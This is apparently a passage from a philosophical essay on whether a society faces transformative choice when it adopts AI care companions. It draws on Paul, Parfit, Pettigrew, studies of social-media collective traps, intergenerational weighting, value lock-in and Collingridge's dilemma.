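A group agent can still change its aims. A state that now thinks it owes old people company could come to think it owes them prompt help instead, and it would then itself face the conflict between earlier and later values. On an account described in the encyclopedia, a transformed person remains the same person but has a new practical identity, made up of things like core preferences and goals. This idea fits states quite well, because a government still owes its predecessors' debts and must honour their treaties, even when it has given up everything they stood for.

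The ignorance Paul describes is harder to attribute to a state. Few people think states have experiences, and List has tentatively argued that group agents are not conscious. If he is right, a state can never learn what anything is like, so it can't have a transformative experience in Paul's strict sense, which requires both epistemic and personal change.

The account helps explain how a majority's commitment to companions could give a reason to someone who voted against them, a question Chang's view left open. If the state is an agent, the commitment may be the state's own and may give officials a reason when they act for the state. But a dissenting citizen at home is not acting for the state, so it is hard to see why her reasons should change.

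A society is also much more loosely organized than a state. It includes families, firms and friendships, and has no procedure for reconciling what they want. Smartphones, for example, spread without a collective vote. When a technology spreads this way, there may be no group agent that is transformed, only changes in individuals and norms.

### What is easier and what is harder

Societies have ways of learning that no individual has. A country can let some towns have companions while others wait, and the people who wait can visit. A couple deciding whether to have children can't run a partial trial like this. Parents also can't stop being parents, but a resident who dislikes the idea of a companion can refuse one or move to a home that has none.

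Societies also hold their earlier and later values at the same time. A mother can only remember what she cared about before her child was born, and her earlier self isn't there to object. In a country halfway through adopting companions, people with the old values and people with the new ones are both alive, and they can argue, vote, and correct each other's account of how things used to be. This helps only if they understand one another. According to the encyclopedia, people whose beliefs are too far apart, as in very polarised politics, lose the ability to take up each other's perspective. A half-transformed country could become polarised in this way.

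The harms are harder to justify when a society makes the choice, because the people who suffer them often aren't the people who benefit. In the earlier survey example, people who adopted companions had a 0.3 chance of rating them at only 10. One person may think this gamble worth taking with her own life, but if a country of ten million adopts companions, about three million people will almost certainly end up at 10. The expected value is the same in both cases, but many of the three million may have voted against companions, whereas the couple who find parenthood hard at least chose it themselves.

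People can also choose each step without choosing where the steps lead. The *Philosophers' Magazine* essay suggests that most transformative experiences are unchosen, and gives the example of health workers who willingly came to work in the pandemic but did not choose to catch the disease that killed them. In a milder case, a family that buys a companion for a grandmother isn't choosing a country in which nobody visits, though many such purchases could lead to one.

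### Vampires and social media

In *Do You Want To Become A Vampire?* (2021), a Center for Humane Technology podcast episode, Paul discusses social media in terms of the vampire problem with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin. In its summary of the episode, the Center asks whose preferences should come first when people decide how to use technology, "ours now, or ours after becoming users". It says that technology changes what people want both individually and collectively, which raises the ethical stakes above those of nudging or persuasion. It also doubts that people can give informed consent to a product that will change the preferences they would use to judge it.

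The summary mentions two ways of choosing. One, based on the religious scholar James Carse's idea of infinite games, is to take whichever path lets the game continue. The other, from Daniel Schmachtenberger, is to take the path that considers more people's "balance sheets". The first is a reason to avoid catastrophe, but it does not help a country decide about companions, because the country would carry on with or without them. Under the second, voters should count everyone affected, but it is unclear whether to count them by their values before or after the change.

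The "ours" in the Center's question treats all users as a single person. In Paul's original story, the vampire friends are witnesses, but they are also a reason to accept, because a person who refuses will be the only human left, with no friends awake in the daytime. Someone could accept the bite for that reason alone, without believing any of the testimony, and still wish that Dracula had never come to town.

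### Paying to be rid of it

Economists have found students in roughly this position. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, ran online experiments with more than 1,000 American college students in the summer of 2023. They measured what TikTok and Instagram were worth to users in three ways:

1. They asked how much money a student would need to give up the platform for four weeks while everyone else kept using it.
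2. They asked the same question, but told the student that the researchers would also offer every other participating student at the university money to leave.
3. They asked whether the student would want all the participating students, herself included, to leave for four weeks, and how much she would pay for this or need to be paid to accept it.

To get honest answers, the researchers tied them to real offers. In the first step, for example, a computer would draw a sum of money for a randomly selected student. If she had said she would leave for less, she would get the whole sum for leaving, and otherwise she would get no offer. Asking for more than she needed could therefore only make her miss a deal she would have liked. In the third step, the other students would each receive the amount they had asked for, so the student deciding for everyone had no reason to worry that she was making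 the others worse off.

| Average among users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed when the others also have an offer to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

Among students who didn't use TikTok, 83% would pay to have others leave it. The figure for Instagram was 56%, though the sample had only 25 people who didn't use it.

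The paper explains the difference between the first and third rows with a simple model. Let *u*(1, *X*) be what using the platform is worth to someone when a fraction *X* of other people use it, and *u*(0, *X*) what not using it is worth. If nobody uses it, the value is zero. Then

payment needed to leave alone = *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, *X*)

value of the platform's existing = *u*(1, *X*)

For the average TikTok user, the first is $55 and the second is −$24, so *u*(0, *X*) is −$79. In the model, being left out for four weeks is as bad as losing $79. The student uses TikTok because losing $24 is better than that. She would be even better off if nobody had it, but she can't bring that about by leaving. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap and compare it to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does what is best given what the others do and everyone ends up worse off.

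Among users who said they would prefer a world without the platform, the most common reason for still using it was fear of missing out, given by 76% for Instagram and 40% for TikTok. The researchers ran the same experiment with map apps such as Google Maps, which people can stop using without feeling excluded. Users on average wanted those apps to exist, and only 5% preferred a world without them. So the social media results are probably not due only to the wording of the questions or a general dislike of technology companies.

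One weakness of the study is that the campus-wide shutdown never happened. The researchers had said they would carry it out if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, but they never did, and they acknowledge that this came close to deception. Students in the Instagram study put the chance of reaching that target at about 45% on average, so they seem to have taken it fairly seriously. As Bursztyn and colleagues point out, the samples were also self-selected, since only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part. Among Instagram users who refused, 39% wanted a world without it, compared with 57% of those who agreed.

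The case is also weaker for Instagram than the averages suggest. Its median user would have needed about $10 to accept a shutdown, so the typical user wanted to keep it, and the average is negative because some people disliked it strongly. For TikTok, 60% would pay for a month without it on campus but only 33% of users preferred a world without it, perhaps because people are more willing to give it up for a month than permanently. The share of trapped users is therefore uncertain, but many students clearly used the platforms daily and wished their whole campus would stop, so a government can learn very little about whether people want a technology to exist from the number of people who use it.

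A trap differs from a transformation because the trapped students know that they dislike the result. They had already lived with the platforms when they answered, so they were judging by values closer to their later ones than to their earlier ones. Many did not approve, so the "as judged by themselves" test would count against the platforms. If the platforms had changed the students' values more thoroughly, the students might no longer have wished to be rid of them, and the experiment would have found no trap. In the same way, people in a country could fall into a trap that they all complain about, then stop complaining as their values changed.

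### Effects that early adopters cannot report

Early adopters are also unusual. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Product market traps in social media* that people who join a small platform usually gain from it, because little fear of missing out is pushing them to join. As the platform grows, more of those who join are caught in the trap.

Suppose that an old man scores his life at 60 while none of his neighbours has a companion. For every tenth of his neighbours who get one, people drop in less often and his score without a companion falls by 5. With a companion he would score his life at 40, however many other people had one. At first he refuses. Once more than four in ten of his neighbours have a companion, his life without one scores less than 40, so he gets one too. He ends up 20 points worse off, and his values have never changed.

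A housebound woman down the road, whom nobody visited, scored 30 without a companion and 70 with one, so she was among the first adopters. A survey taken when a tenth of the town had companions would have included people like her. Their answers would have been honest but a poor guide to how general adoption would affect the old man.

The same person can also give different reports of a platform as more people join it. Bursztyn and colleagues infer that the average student would enjoy being one of the few users on campus, but would rather the platform disappeared once everyone is on it. They suggest that some students may like the status of having access when others don't, or may want the information but dislike dealing with their classmates online. If so, even an early adopter who later falls into the trap may have sincerely recommended the platform at the start.

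Giving up a technology by oneself also differs from giving it up along with everyone else. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) used the uncertainty over a proposed American ban on TikTok to compare the two. People valued other social apps substantially more if all users lost TikTok at once than if they alone lost it, presumably because their friends would be moving to those apps too. Studying one person at a time could therefore lead researchers to the wrong conclusion about which apps are substitutes.

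Randomised trials have the same limitation. If a country puts companions into 100 care homes, nursing schools will stay open because the other homes still need nurses. If every home adopts them, the schools may close, wages may fall, and families may move further away because they assume their parents are being looked after. The trial can't measure those effects, even if it perfectly measures what happens inside the 100 homes.

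Companies also have a reason to make refusal unpleasant, since people may buy a product to avoid the disadvantages of not having it as well as for its benefits. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of the iPhone, which shows messages from Android phones in green bubbles, making it obvious who doesn't own one. A company that sold companions could persuade clinics to take bookings through them. The old man would then have another reason to give in, and the company would count him as a satisfied customer.

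### What would settle it

The disagreement is partly about what Paul's problem requires. If it requires someone who will learn what the new life is like, only individuals can face it, and a society faces it only through its members. If a conflict between earlier and later standards is enough, states and perhaps looser institutions can face it too. No experiment can settle which reading is right. Paul's definition supports the narrower one, but anyone who cares mainly about whose values should guide the choice has good reason to prefer the wider one.

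Researchers could study how technologies change societies by interviewing the same people before and after a technology reaches whole towns at different dates, as Jensen and Oster did with cable television in Indian villages. They could ask people what they care about, how much they would need to be paid to give up the technology while others kept it, and whether they would want everyone to give it up. If only users' values changed, the change would mostly be individual transformation. If people who had refused the technology changed about as much as those who used it, shared norms would be the better explanation. If nobody's values changed but most people used the technology and wanted everyone to give it up, the town would be in a collective trap, and it would need a way to act together more than a theory of transformative choice. To study AI companions this way, researchers would have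 to conduct the first interviews while some towns are still without them.

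## How much earlier and later generations should count

Pettigrew developed the weighted sum for a single person whose values change. Aneri, who may join the police, will live with the result of her choice and may herself gain later from anything she gives up now. When a country adopts AI companions, most of those who hold the later values will be different people from those who hold the earlier ones. An old man who spends his last years with a companion he dislikes gets nothing back when his great-grandchildren like theirs.

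The voters can't ask those great-grandchildren what they think, but they can study countries that adopted companions earlier. Danaher's *Axiological Futurism* argues that people need to study future values systematically and sets out methods for doing it. Even a good forecast of what later people will value leaves open how much their values should count, and whether those people exist at all may depend on the vote.

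### Three rules

If *w* is the weight on the earlier values, adopting is worth 80 − 50*w* and staying is worth 60, so adopting is better when *w* is below 0.4. Several simple rules for choosing *w* give different results.

A voter might weight each set of values by the number of people who hold it. If one generation holds today's values and four later generations of the same size would hold the later ones, today's values get a fifth of the weight. Then *w* is 0.2, adopting scores 70, and the country adopts. Another voter might give both sets of values the same weight, however many people hold them. Then *w* is 0.5, adopting scores 55, and the country declines.

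Under both rules, later people score only the country they would live in, while present people score both options. Someone who thinks this unfair could let the values of people who would exist only after adoption count when scoring staying as well. Those values give staying a 20, so staying is worth

60*w* + 20(1 − *w*) = 20 + 40*w*

Adopting now wins whenever 80 − 50*w* is more than 20 + 40*w*, which is when *w* is below two thirds instead of 0.4.

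| Rule | Weight on earlier values | Staying | Adopting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each generation counts equally | 0.2 | 60 | 70 | Adopt |
| Each set of values counts equally | 0.5 | 60 | 55 | Stay |
| Each set counts equally, and later values also score staying | 0.5 | 40 | 55 | Adopt |

(Briggs's proposal produces the same 40 and 55, but there the later values bear on staying only if the country really does adopt. Here they count whatever the country does.)

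Anyone who counts every person equally has to decide how many later generations to include. Including two is already enough to favour adoption, with a score of 63. If the future is long, *w* shrinks towards zero, and the voters would have almost no say in any choice with lasting effects. One solution is to give each generation half the weight of the one before. The weights 1, ½, ¼ and so on never add up to more than 2, so the voters keep at least half of the total and the country rejects the technology however many generations follow. But a discount of a tenth per generation would favour adoption, and it is hard to see why one rate would be right and the other wrong.

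The voters could also count past generations. If four dead generations shared today's values and counted as much as the four to come, *w* would be 5/9 and adopting would score 52. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Boonin holds the uncommon view that past preferences matter even when the people who had them have died.

Giving each set of values equal weight makes sense if you think of values as positions in an argument, which get no stronger when more people repeat them. If four generations all learned their values from companions, their agreement is not independent evidence for those values. But anyone who weights sets equally has to decide what counts as one set. If later people divided into two schools that both scored adopting at 80 for different reasons, there would be three sets, and adopting would win with a score of 63.

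Using later values to score staying has an odd consequence. Suppose a company designed its companions so that users came to despise the old care homes and scored them at 0 instead of 20. The threshold would rise from two thirds to about 0.73, even if life with companions were no better. The rule also has no obvious limit. If people who would exist only after adoption have a say about staying, then so do the people who would exist if the country made every eighteen-year-old care for the old, or made any of many other changes.

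### People who exist only because of the vote

In Pettigrew's manuscript, Deborah has a virus and is deciding when to conceive. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, the risk disappears, but she will have a different child, from different gametes. Pettigrew uses the case to show how Deborah's values would depend on her choice, since she would come to love whichever child she had. The case also illustrates Derek Parfit's non-identity problem. A child conceived now can't complain that Deborah should have waited, because that child would then never have existed.

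The same thing happens on the scale of a country. In Parfit's Depletion case, a community uses up certain resources instead of conserving them. The policy changes whom people meet and when they have children, so after enough time it has produced a different population. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, a responsible environmental policy likewise very probably makes no particular future person better off, and only brings an entirely different, better-off set of people into existence. If the people who live with the depletion have lives worth living, it is hard to name anyone it harmed, yet most people think the community did wrong.

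That judgement conflicts with the widely shared view that an act can be wrong only if it makes things worse for some person who exists or will exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this view the person-affecting intuition.

A voter who accepts the intuition can leave out three of the four later generations when she votes on companions. Companions in homes and schools would surely change who has children with whom, and when, so after a few decades nearly everyone born in the country would be someone who would not otherwise have existed. But she has to count today's five-year-olds, who will exist whichever way the vote goes and have yet to form most of their values. If there are as many of them as adults, *w* is 0.5 and adopting companions scores 55, down from 70 when everyone was counted, so she votes no.

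Most people will not want to accept everything her principle implies. Suppose that companions would serve the first two generations well but, through some slow effect on how children learn to talk, leave the third and fourth with lives that they themselves scored at 10. Under her principle, those people would have no complaint as long as they were glad to be alive. Someone who thinks their poor lives count against adoption has to compare outcomes without asking whether those outcomes are better or worse for particular people. But then the contentment of people who don't yet exist also counts in favour of adoption, unless some further principle justifies treating contentment and poor lives differently.

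This impersonal way of comparing outcomes also has a problem. Its simplest version adds up how well everyone's life goes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that at least some such theories lead to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. Parfit looked for a theory that would avoid both problems, which he called Theory X, but did not find one.

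The choice may also affect the vote directly by changing how many people there are. If people with companions had fewer children, so that the four later generations together were only as large as two of today's, *w* would be a third and adopting would score 63 instead of 70. A technology that raised the birth rate would give its supporters more weight. It seems wrong that population size should affect whether companions are good for the people who live with them.

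### The case for each side

People who favour the earlier generation often point out that its members would have to dismiss the carers, reorganise the schools and get used to the machines. This upheaval is a good reason to score adopting low, but probably not a reason to give that generation extra weight. The voters' overall score of 30 for adopting already includes the upheaval, so a voter who also raises *w* because of it counts it twice.

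Some reasons for giving later generations less weight depend on counting the same uncertainty twice. Jeremy Bentham thought that people should consider how soon a future pleasure will come. The philosopher C. I. Lewis suggested that Bentham may only have meant that nearer pleasures are more certain. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, answers that this would make the advice redundant, since Bentham already tells people to consider how likely a pleasure is. Likewise, voters who are unsure what people will want in a hundred years should include that doubt in the probabilities, and not also use it to give those people less weight.

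The power to choose is different, because the scores don't reflect it. One could extend Pettigrew's comparison with a head of department, who may favour their own projects a little, by treating each generation as holding the post in turn. That would justify a moderate tilt towards today's voters, perhaps a *w* of 0.3 where weighting by number of people gives 0.2, which wouldn't change the result. But the comparison is weaker for generations than for colleagues, because a head of department has to face the others and will work under one of them in a few years, while great-grandchildren can't object until it is too late. That may be a reason for the present generation to take more care of later generations' interests than a head would of colleagues'.

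The main reasons to give weight to later people are that there are more of them and they live with the result for longest. There are also goods that only earlier people can provide. Blackford mentions the philosopher Jonathan Glover's 1984 suggestion that human beings might one day reach the limit of what their minds can understand about the universe, and that their descendants might be thankful that someone had decided in advance to raise it. But if nobody had, the descendants might be quite content without it. Their thanks would therefore depend on which choice was made, as does the approval of people who grew up with companions.

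Both sides therefore have a real consideration in their favor, but neither consideration gives a specific weight for each generation. Counting people looks like the most precise rule, but someone has to choose a cut-off.

### Tastes and convictions

All three rules add values up, and Parfit gives a reason to doubt that people can always do this with their own. He imagines that for fifty years he works to save Venice and pays regularly into a fund for it. Throughout, his two strongest desires are that Venice should survive and that he should be one of the people who save it, and neither desire is conditional on his continuing to care. Then a new passion takes hold of him and he stops caring. If the strength and duration of desires both count, and past desires count equally with present ones, he ought to keep paying for the few years he has left, although he will never again want to, and most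 people find that hard to believe.

A defender of the fund might reply that he changed his mind, and that a person can ignore desires he dropped for that reason. Parfit thinks this is plausible when the desire depended on a value judgement that the person now rejects. But many desires fade without a change of mind, as when someone hopes a stranger on a train will succeed and has forgotten about her a month later.

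When a country's values shift, most of the people who held the old ones died still holding them, unlike Parfit's man, who gave his up. Suppose a generation spent fifty years building a system of human care, and its grandchildren dismantle it. On one theory of a good life that Parfit discusses, it would be worse for someone if his life's work came to nothing after his death, even if he never learned of it. Parfit considers both this claim and its denial defensible.

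Luper argues in *Past Desires and the Dead* that Parfit can dismiss his old wish to write poetry without dismissing the wishes of the dead. Some readers think that anyone who gives no weight to their own past desires must also think that events after a person's death can't matter to that person, but Luper argues that this inference relies on an ambiguity. He also doubts Parfit's case against past desires.

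Parfit's argument about the future matters more for the vote. He borrows an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, in which a young man values sex, spontaneity, frequent risks and strong emotions, but believes that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. If the young man thinks of these as tastes, he can prudently keep open the path to a respectable middle age. But if he thinks his future values are worthless, Parfit argues that it would be irrational to give them the same weight as the values he believes in, and that he should not avoid signing a petition just because it would embarrass him at forty-five. Where reasons depend on ideals or value judgements, a person has to give priority to those he accepts now.

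The weighted sum fits some disagreements between generations much better than others. If today's voters simply like having a human being around, that is a taste, and it would be selfish to impose it on people who will like something else. But if they believe that a society owes its old people human company, and that it would be wrong to leave them without it even if they had stopped minding, they can't treat that belief as one taste among several, because giving it a weight of 0.2 would mean acting as if it were probably false.

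Parfit also considers someone who expects to grow wiser, and so seems to have a reason to prefer his future values. But if he can predict a particular change of mind and thinks the new view will be better justified, he already holds that view. Someone who expects to become less wise should trust his earlier judgement instead. Parfit observes that many poets choose worse and worse poems for successive editions of their selected poems.

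A sceptic could still ask why the voters should assume that they, out of all past and future generations, happen to be right. Parfit takes this worry seriously, but he points out that if it is arrogant for a person to favour his present values, it is just as arrogant to favour the values he holds at some time in his own life over other people's. He ought to give equal weight to everyone who is as likely to be right as he is. For a country, that would mean its neighbours as well as its descendants. A voter moved by this worry can't stop at adding four future generations of her compatriots, because the view of a thoughtful foreigner who has considered the matter today deserves the same weight.

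### Predicting a moral revolution

Large changes in morality have happened before and will presumably happen again. In *The Normative Significance of Future Moral Revolutions*, Danaher and Hopster (2022) ask how that prospect should affect people now, and sort the possible answers into eight types. They don't defend any of them, but aim to show what the answers depend on, including how confident people are about the coming change, whether the response concerns what to do or what to believe, and which view of the nature of morality people start from.

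Their distinctions help with cases like meat production. Suppose a legislature becomes confident that people in 2100 will condemn factory farming. It might respond practically, by subsidising substitutes to make the change less painful, or it might treat the forecast as evidence and start to doubt its own view. The second response makes sense only if later people are likely to have learned something. If moral change is discovery, predicting it resembles predicting what physicists will conclude in ten years. Otherwise the forecast is more like a prediction about fashion, though the legislature may still want to prepare for the change.

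The less flattering reading has some support. A forum post, *Predicting Future Morality*, reports the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that changed circumstances explain the last few centuries of moral change better than progress in moral reasoning does. Its example is the sexual revolution, which followed the pill after a lag. Hanson's suggestion may not cover every case, and changed circumstances can lead people to notice something true, as cable television may have done for some women in rural India. But if he is broadly right, the fact that people will come to believe something is only weak evidence that it is true.

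The companions present a further difficulty, because the forecast that people will score them at 80 holds only if the country adopts them. This forecast is evidence about how companions affect people. If people in countries without companions were also coming to think that prompt help matters more than company, the voters would have some reason to think that this view was more than an effect of using companions.

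### A standard that belongs to neither generation

If we had a standard for judging which values are better, we wouldn't need to weight different generations' values against each other. People do seem to judge their own standards from outside. The philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that since people can see human nature as a mixture of good and bad, they must have a standard of goodness somewhat independent of it. Blackford agrees that this seems reasonable but notes that Buchanan doesn't identify where the standard comes from or whether it has objective authority. Blackford suggests that finding fault with human nature may be part of human nature, in which case the standard might change along with the people who apply it.

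Philosophers who think that some values are objectively correct avoid that problem. Pettigrew rejects their position as implausibly strong. Even if they are right, voters still don't know *which* values are correct, so they again need a number between 0 and 1, this time their degree of confidence *p* that the earlier values are correct. If we assume for simplicity that the later values are correct whenever the earlier ones are not, adopting is worth 80 − 50*p*.

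If the later values are correct, the old care homes deserve a 20, even if no one ever comes to hold those values. Staying is therefore worth 20 + 40*p*, the same formula as in the rule that gave a say to people who would exist only after adoption. That rule looked strange as a way of being fair to people who may never exist, but it is quite a natural way to handle doubt about which values are correct. It sets a demanding condition, since the voters should refuse companions only if they are more than two-thirds sure of their present values. The calculation still has the problem of putting both generations' values on a common scale, and it ignores the possibility that both generations are wrong.

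A theory of moral progress might help to raise or lower *p*. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell warn in *What Is Moral Progress?* against defining progress as better compliance with the norms that people now think valid. Moral understanding is fallible, and people can find mistakes in it, including in their idea of progress. The warning is sensible, but it means that the voters can't score the future country for progress by checking it against their own list. They could instead ask whether its people will still be good at finding their mistakes. That would favour a companion that argued with people over one that agreed with them, although it wouldn't settle how much human company is worth.

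The remaining candidate is what people would endorse after ideal reflection, with all the facts, no confusion, and as much time as they need. This standard does not depend on any claim about objective values. Its usefulness depends on whether people who start with different values would reach the same conclusions. If today's voters and their great-grandchildren would settle on the same scores, every value of *w* would give the same result. Otherwise, voters would still have to decide how much each generation should count, though both sides would be better informed.

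The two voters' weightings in the care-home example show why convergence isn't guaranteed. One gave human company a weight of 0.7 and prompt help 0.3, and the other reversed the weights. They agree that the understaffed home scores 80 for company and 20 for help, and the companion home 10 and 90. No further fact about the homes would require either voter to change their weights. Experience might lead them to, but the order could matter, because someone who lived first with human carers and then with companions might end up with different values from someone who did the reverse.

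There is some reason for optimism. People who argue seriously often find that their principles conflict, and some views become less convincing once their holders understand what they imply. People in any generation will also share many needs. But MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures* that a near-ideal future, which he calls eutopia, is fragile, partly because its value may be a product of several factors. If so, two people who agree about which factors matter could still disagree about how to combine them. Multiplying the scores for company and help, instead of adding weighted shares, gives the understaffed home 16 out of 100 and the companion home 9.

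People can sometimes agree on an option without agreeing on values. The ballot in the example offered only the two extremes. The third home, where a companion took the night calls so that the nurses had time to talk, scored 70 for company and 90 for help. The voter who cares more about company gives it 76, the voter who cares more about help gives it 84, and both prefer it to either of the others. Multiplying the two scores gives it 63, which also puts it far ahead. Only someone who gave company a weight above 0.875 would still choose the understaffed home. So before a country argues about how much its great-grandchildren should count, it would do well to look for an option both generations would choose.

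### Lock-in and drift

A voter who set *w* at 1, and made sure that every later legislature did the same, would fix today's values for good. This is an example of value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes fixed for a very long time. MacAskill, the philosopher most associated with warnings about lock-in, thinks the best futures are a narrow target. If he is right, the values of one country in one decade are unlikely to have hit it, and after a lock-in nobody could correct the error.

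The philosopher Regina Rini (2015) adds a political objection to any attempt to shape what later people think. Generations already disagree about sampling and remixing digital media, a technology only about thirty years old, so it would be rash to settle now what people should think about media that won't be invented for another century. She also suspects that today's moral attitudes may reflect harmful ideologies and economic interests. People who benefit from existing power would probably own the tools for passing these attitudes on, and she fears this would make later generations less willing to question oppressive norms.

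The opposite policy, with *w* at 0 in every vote, means accepting whatever values result, so any technology would pass if its users ended up preferring it. If Hanson is right about what drives moral change, nothing about that process makes later values wiser. The country's values would depend on its circumstances, and some people would have far more influence over those circumstances than others. A firm that trains the companions would shape future morality as surely as a legislature that wrote today's values into a constitution.

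Adoption can also cause lock-in. Companions that taught every child much the same things might hold a country's values steady for centuries, and counting heads would favour them for it. Adopting averaged 70 in the head count because all four later generations scored it at 80. If values kept changing instead, and those generations scored companions at 80, 60, 40 and 40, the average with the voters' 30 would be 50, and the country should refuse. The companions would be equally pleasant for the first generation in both cases, but they would win only where they had stopped later generations from changing their minds.

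Giving full weight only to generations that remain able to disagree could correct this serious fault in the rule. A country would have to find out whether its voters' grandchildren still argued about companions, whether those who disliked companions could say so without embarrassment, and whether anyone ever won such an argument. The same condition applies to today's voters. If their preference for human carers has survived only because nobody was free to challenge it, it has no better claim to full weight.

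### Looking for convergence

Experiments could test some of this. Researchers could bring together people from countries with and without companions and ask them how much company and help matter. The participants would spend some months in each other's care homes and argue about what they found, and the researchers would then ask again. If both groups moved to roughly the same weighting from opposite sides, the choice of *w* would matter much less. If each group returned to its old view soon after going home, ideal reflection would look like a poor solution. Half of each group should see the other country's homes first, so that the researchers could separate the effect of the order from the effect of the argument.

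A good result would still need careful interpretation. People who eat together for months may agree out of friendliness, and both groups could come to share a mistake common in their time. Surveys in countries that had never had companions would help with the second problem, especially if they ran for decades.

Surveys cannot settle whether people who will never exist have a claim on the voters, or whether moral beliefs can be true. But these questions affect the result only when *w*, the weight a voter gives the earlier values, is between 0.4 and two thirds. Voters outside that range can vote without answering them.

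## Whether a society can try a technology and turn back

Voters who disagree about how much their great-grandchildren should count may still agree to try AI companions in a few towns and stop if things go badly. Blackford recommends small steps with pauses, and Ullmann-Margalit advises people to keep the option of turning back. This advice is attractive because it seems to put off the argument about values until there is some evidence, but a trial helps only if the country can still reverse course when the evidence arrives and the people judging the trial can still recognise a bad result.

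### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why societies find new technologies hard to control. Early on, a government can easily change or stop a technology, but nobody knows what it will do. Once its effects are clear, people's jobs, habits and investments depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car, which a British royal commission studied in the 1900s. The commission thought the most serious problem was the dust cars threw up from untarred roads. By the time people understood the other problems, they had built their towns around driving.

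Collingridge advised societies to prefer technologies that they could correct cheaply after a mistake, rather than expect better forecasting to solve this problem. A country that took his advice would keep training nurses while it tried companions, and would not let one firm run every care home.

Kudina and Verbeek argue in *Ethics from Within* (2018) that technologies also affect the values people use to evaluate them. Companions could therefore become permanent because the country could no longer remove them, because it no longer wanted to, or for both reasons. An outsider who saw only that the country had kept them could not tell which.

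Kudina and Verbeek looked for signs of changing values in online discussions of Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in camera and display, while the product was still new. They found people working out new meanings of privacy as they argued about the device, and they offer this kind of study as a modest way to anticipate change. It could give a government some warning, but few of the commenters can have used the device for long, so their comments are weak evidence of what a society would think after wearing it for twenty years.

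### What a trial is worth

Economists can put a value on keeping options open. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered developments that nobody can undo, such as building on a wilderness. If people may later learn how much the wilderness is worth to them, waiting has a value, known as quasi-option value, that a simple comparison of costs and benefits leaves out. This is because they can still build later, but can't restore the wilderness once they have built on it. According to the OECD, quasi-option value arises only when a decision is uncertain and irreversible and there is a chance to learn more before making it.

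Suppose that adopting companions has a 0.4 probability of leaving the country 50 points better off than if it stayed as it is, and a 0.6 probability of leaving it 50 points worse off. (The numbers are again invented.) Adopting outright has an expected value of 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 50 = −10, so the country should refuse, which has a value of 0. But suppose it can first run a trial that leaves it 5 points worse off and shows for certain which outcome adoption would bring, without changing the standard used to score the outcomes. It would then adopt only if the outcome were good, so running the trial first has an expected value of 0.4 × 50 − 5 = 15.

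That result depends on two things going right. Turning back has to be cheap. If the homes in the trial have dismissed their carers and it costs 25 points to replace them, the country pays that cost in the bad case, and the trial is worth 20 − 0.6 × 25 − 5 = 0. People also have to reject companions when companions are bad for them. If living with companions leads people to approve 90% of the bad cases, the trial is worth

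0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 0.9 × 50 − 5 = −12

| Policy | Worth |
|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 |
| Adopt outright | −10 |
| Trial that rejects every bad case | 15 |
| The same trial, if turning back costs 25 | 0 |
| Trial after which people approve 90% of bad cases | −12 |

The last trial is worse than adopting without a trial, because running it loses 5 points and it stops only one bad case in ten, which saves 3. More generally, if *q* is the share of bad cases that people come to approve of, the trial is worth 15 − 30*q* points. The country should refuse the technology rather than run a trial if *q* is above one half. If *q* is above five sixths, even adopting without a trial is better than running one.

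Someone who thinks that the people who have changed should judge will reject this sum, because they don't count a case as bad if people approve of it after living with it. If each approved case counts as +50, the same trial is worth 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 0.9 × 50 − 5 = 42. Voters therefore have to decide whose values count before they can say whether the trial is worth running, although the main appeal of a trial was that it would let them avoid that decision.

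The comparison with wilderness also fails when waiting brings little new information. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whatever people did with the land. Information about companions may arrive that way if neighbouring countries have adopted them. Suppose the country can learn the answer by watching its neighbours for ten years, but loses a fifth of any benefit by waiting. Waiting is then worth 0.4 × 40 = 16, slightly more than the perfect trial, and nobody at home has been changed. But if no other country has companions, voters learn very little by waiting, and they can learn more only by letting some of their own people be changed.

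Uncertainty about future values can be a reason to keep options open. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) derives the value of conserving things like biodiversity from people's uncertainty about their future preferences, and finds that this value can be a powerful motive for conservation. A country might keep its nursing schools for the same reason, in case later generations want human carers. This reason is weaker if companions make later generations unlikely to want human carers, since an option that is unlikely to be used is worth little to those who hold it.

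### How the Amish decide

The Old Order Amish, Christian communities in North America known for travelling by horse and buggy, have a long record of testing and limiting technologies. According to Elizabethtown College, which has a centre for Amish studies, they refuse televisions, radios and personal computers outright but readily buy gas grills, shop tools and some farm equipment. *Amish Technology* (Wetmore 2007) reports that they judge a technology by whether it reinforces their tradition and religion, and that compatibility alone is not enough. They favour technologies that promote humility, equality and simplicity, and have rejected the car because of its speed and glamour.

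Amish rules often distinguish between using a device and owning it. *Lessons of Amish Hackers* (Kelly, 2010) reports that men who work in small factories get there in hired vans driven by outsiders. The sociologist Donald Kraybill, quoted in the Institute for Family Studies' *A Third Way*, explains that the taboo on owning cars is meant to keep people travelling locally by horse and so preserve a community whose members meet face to face.

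The Amish also consider what a device might lead to. Peaceful Societies, summarising Wetmore's article, gives the example of inverters, which turn a battery's current into the kind that household appliances use. The Amish see a danger in them because the same electricity could power a television or a computer. This foresight would have protected the country that drifted into adopting companions through three small votes.

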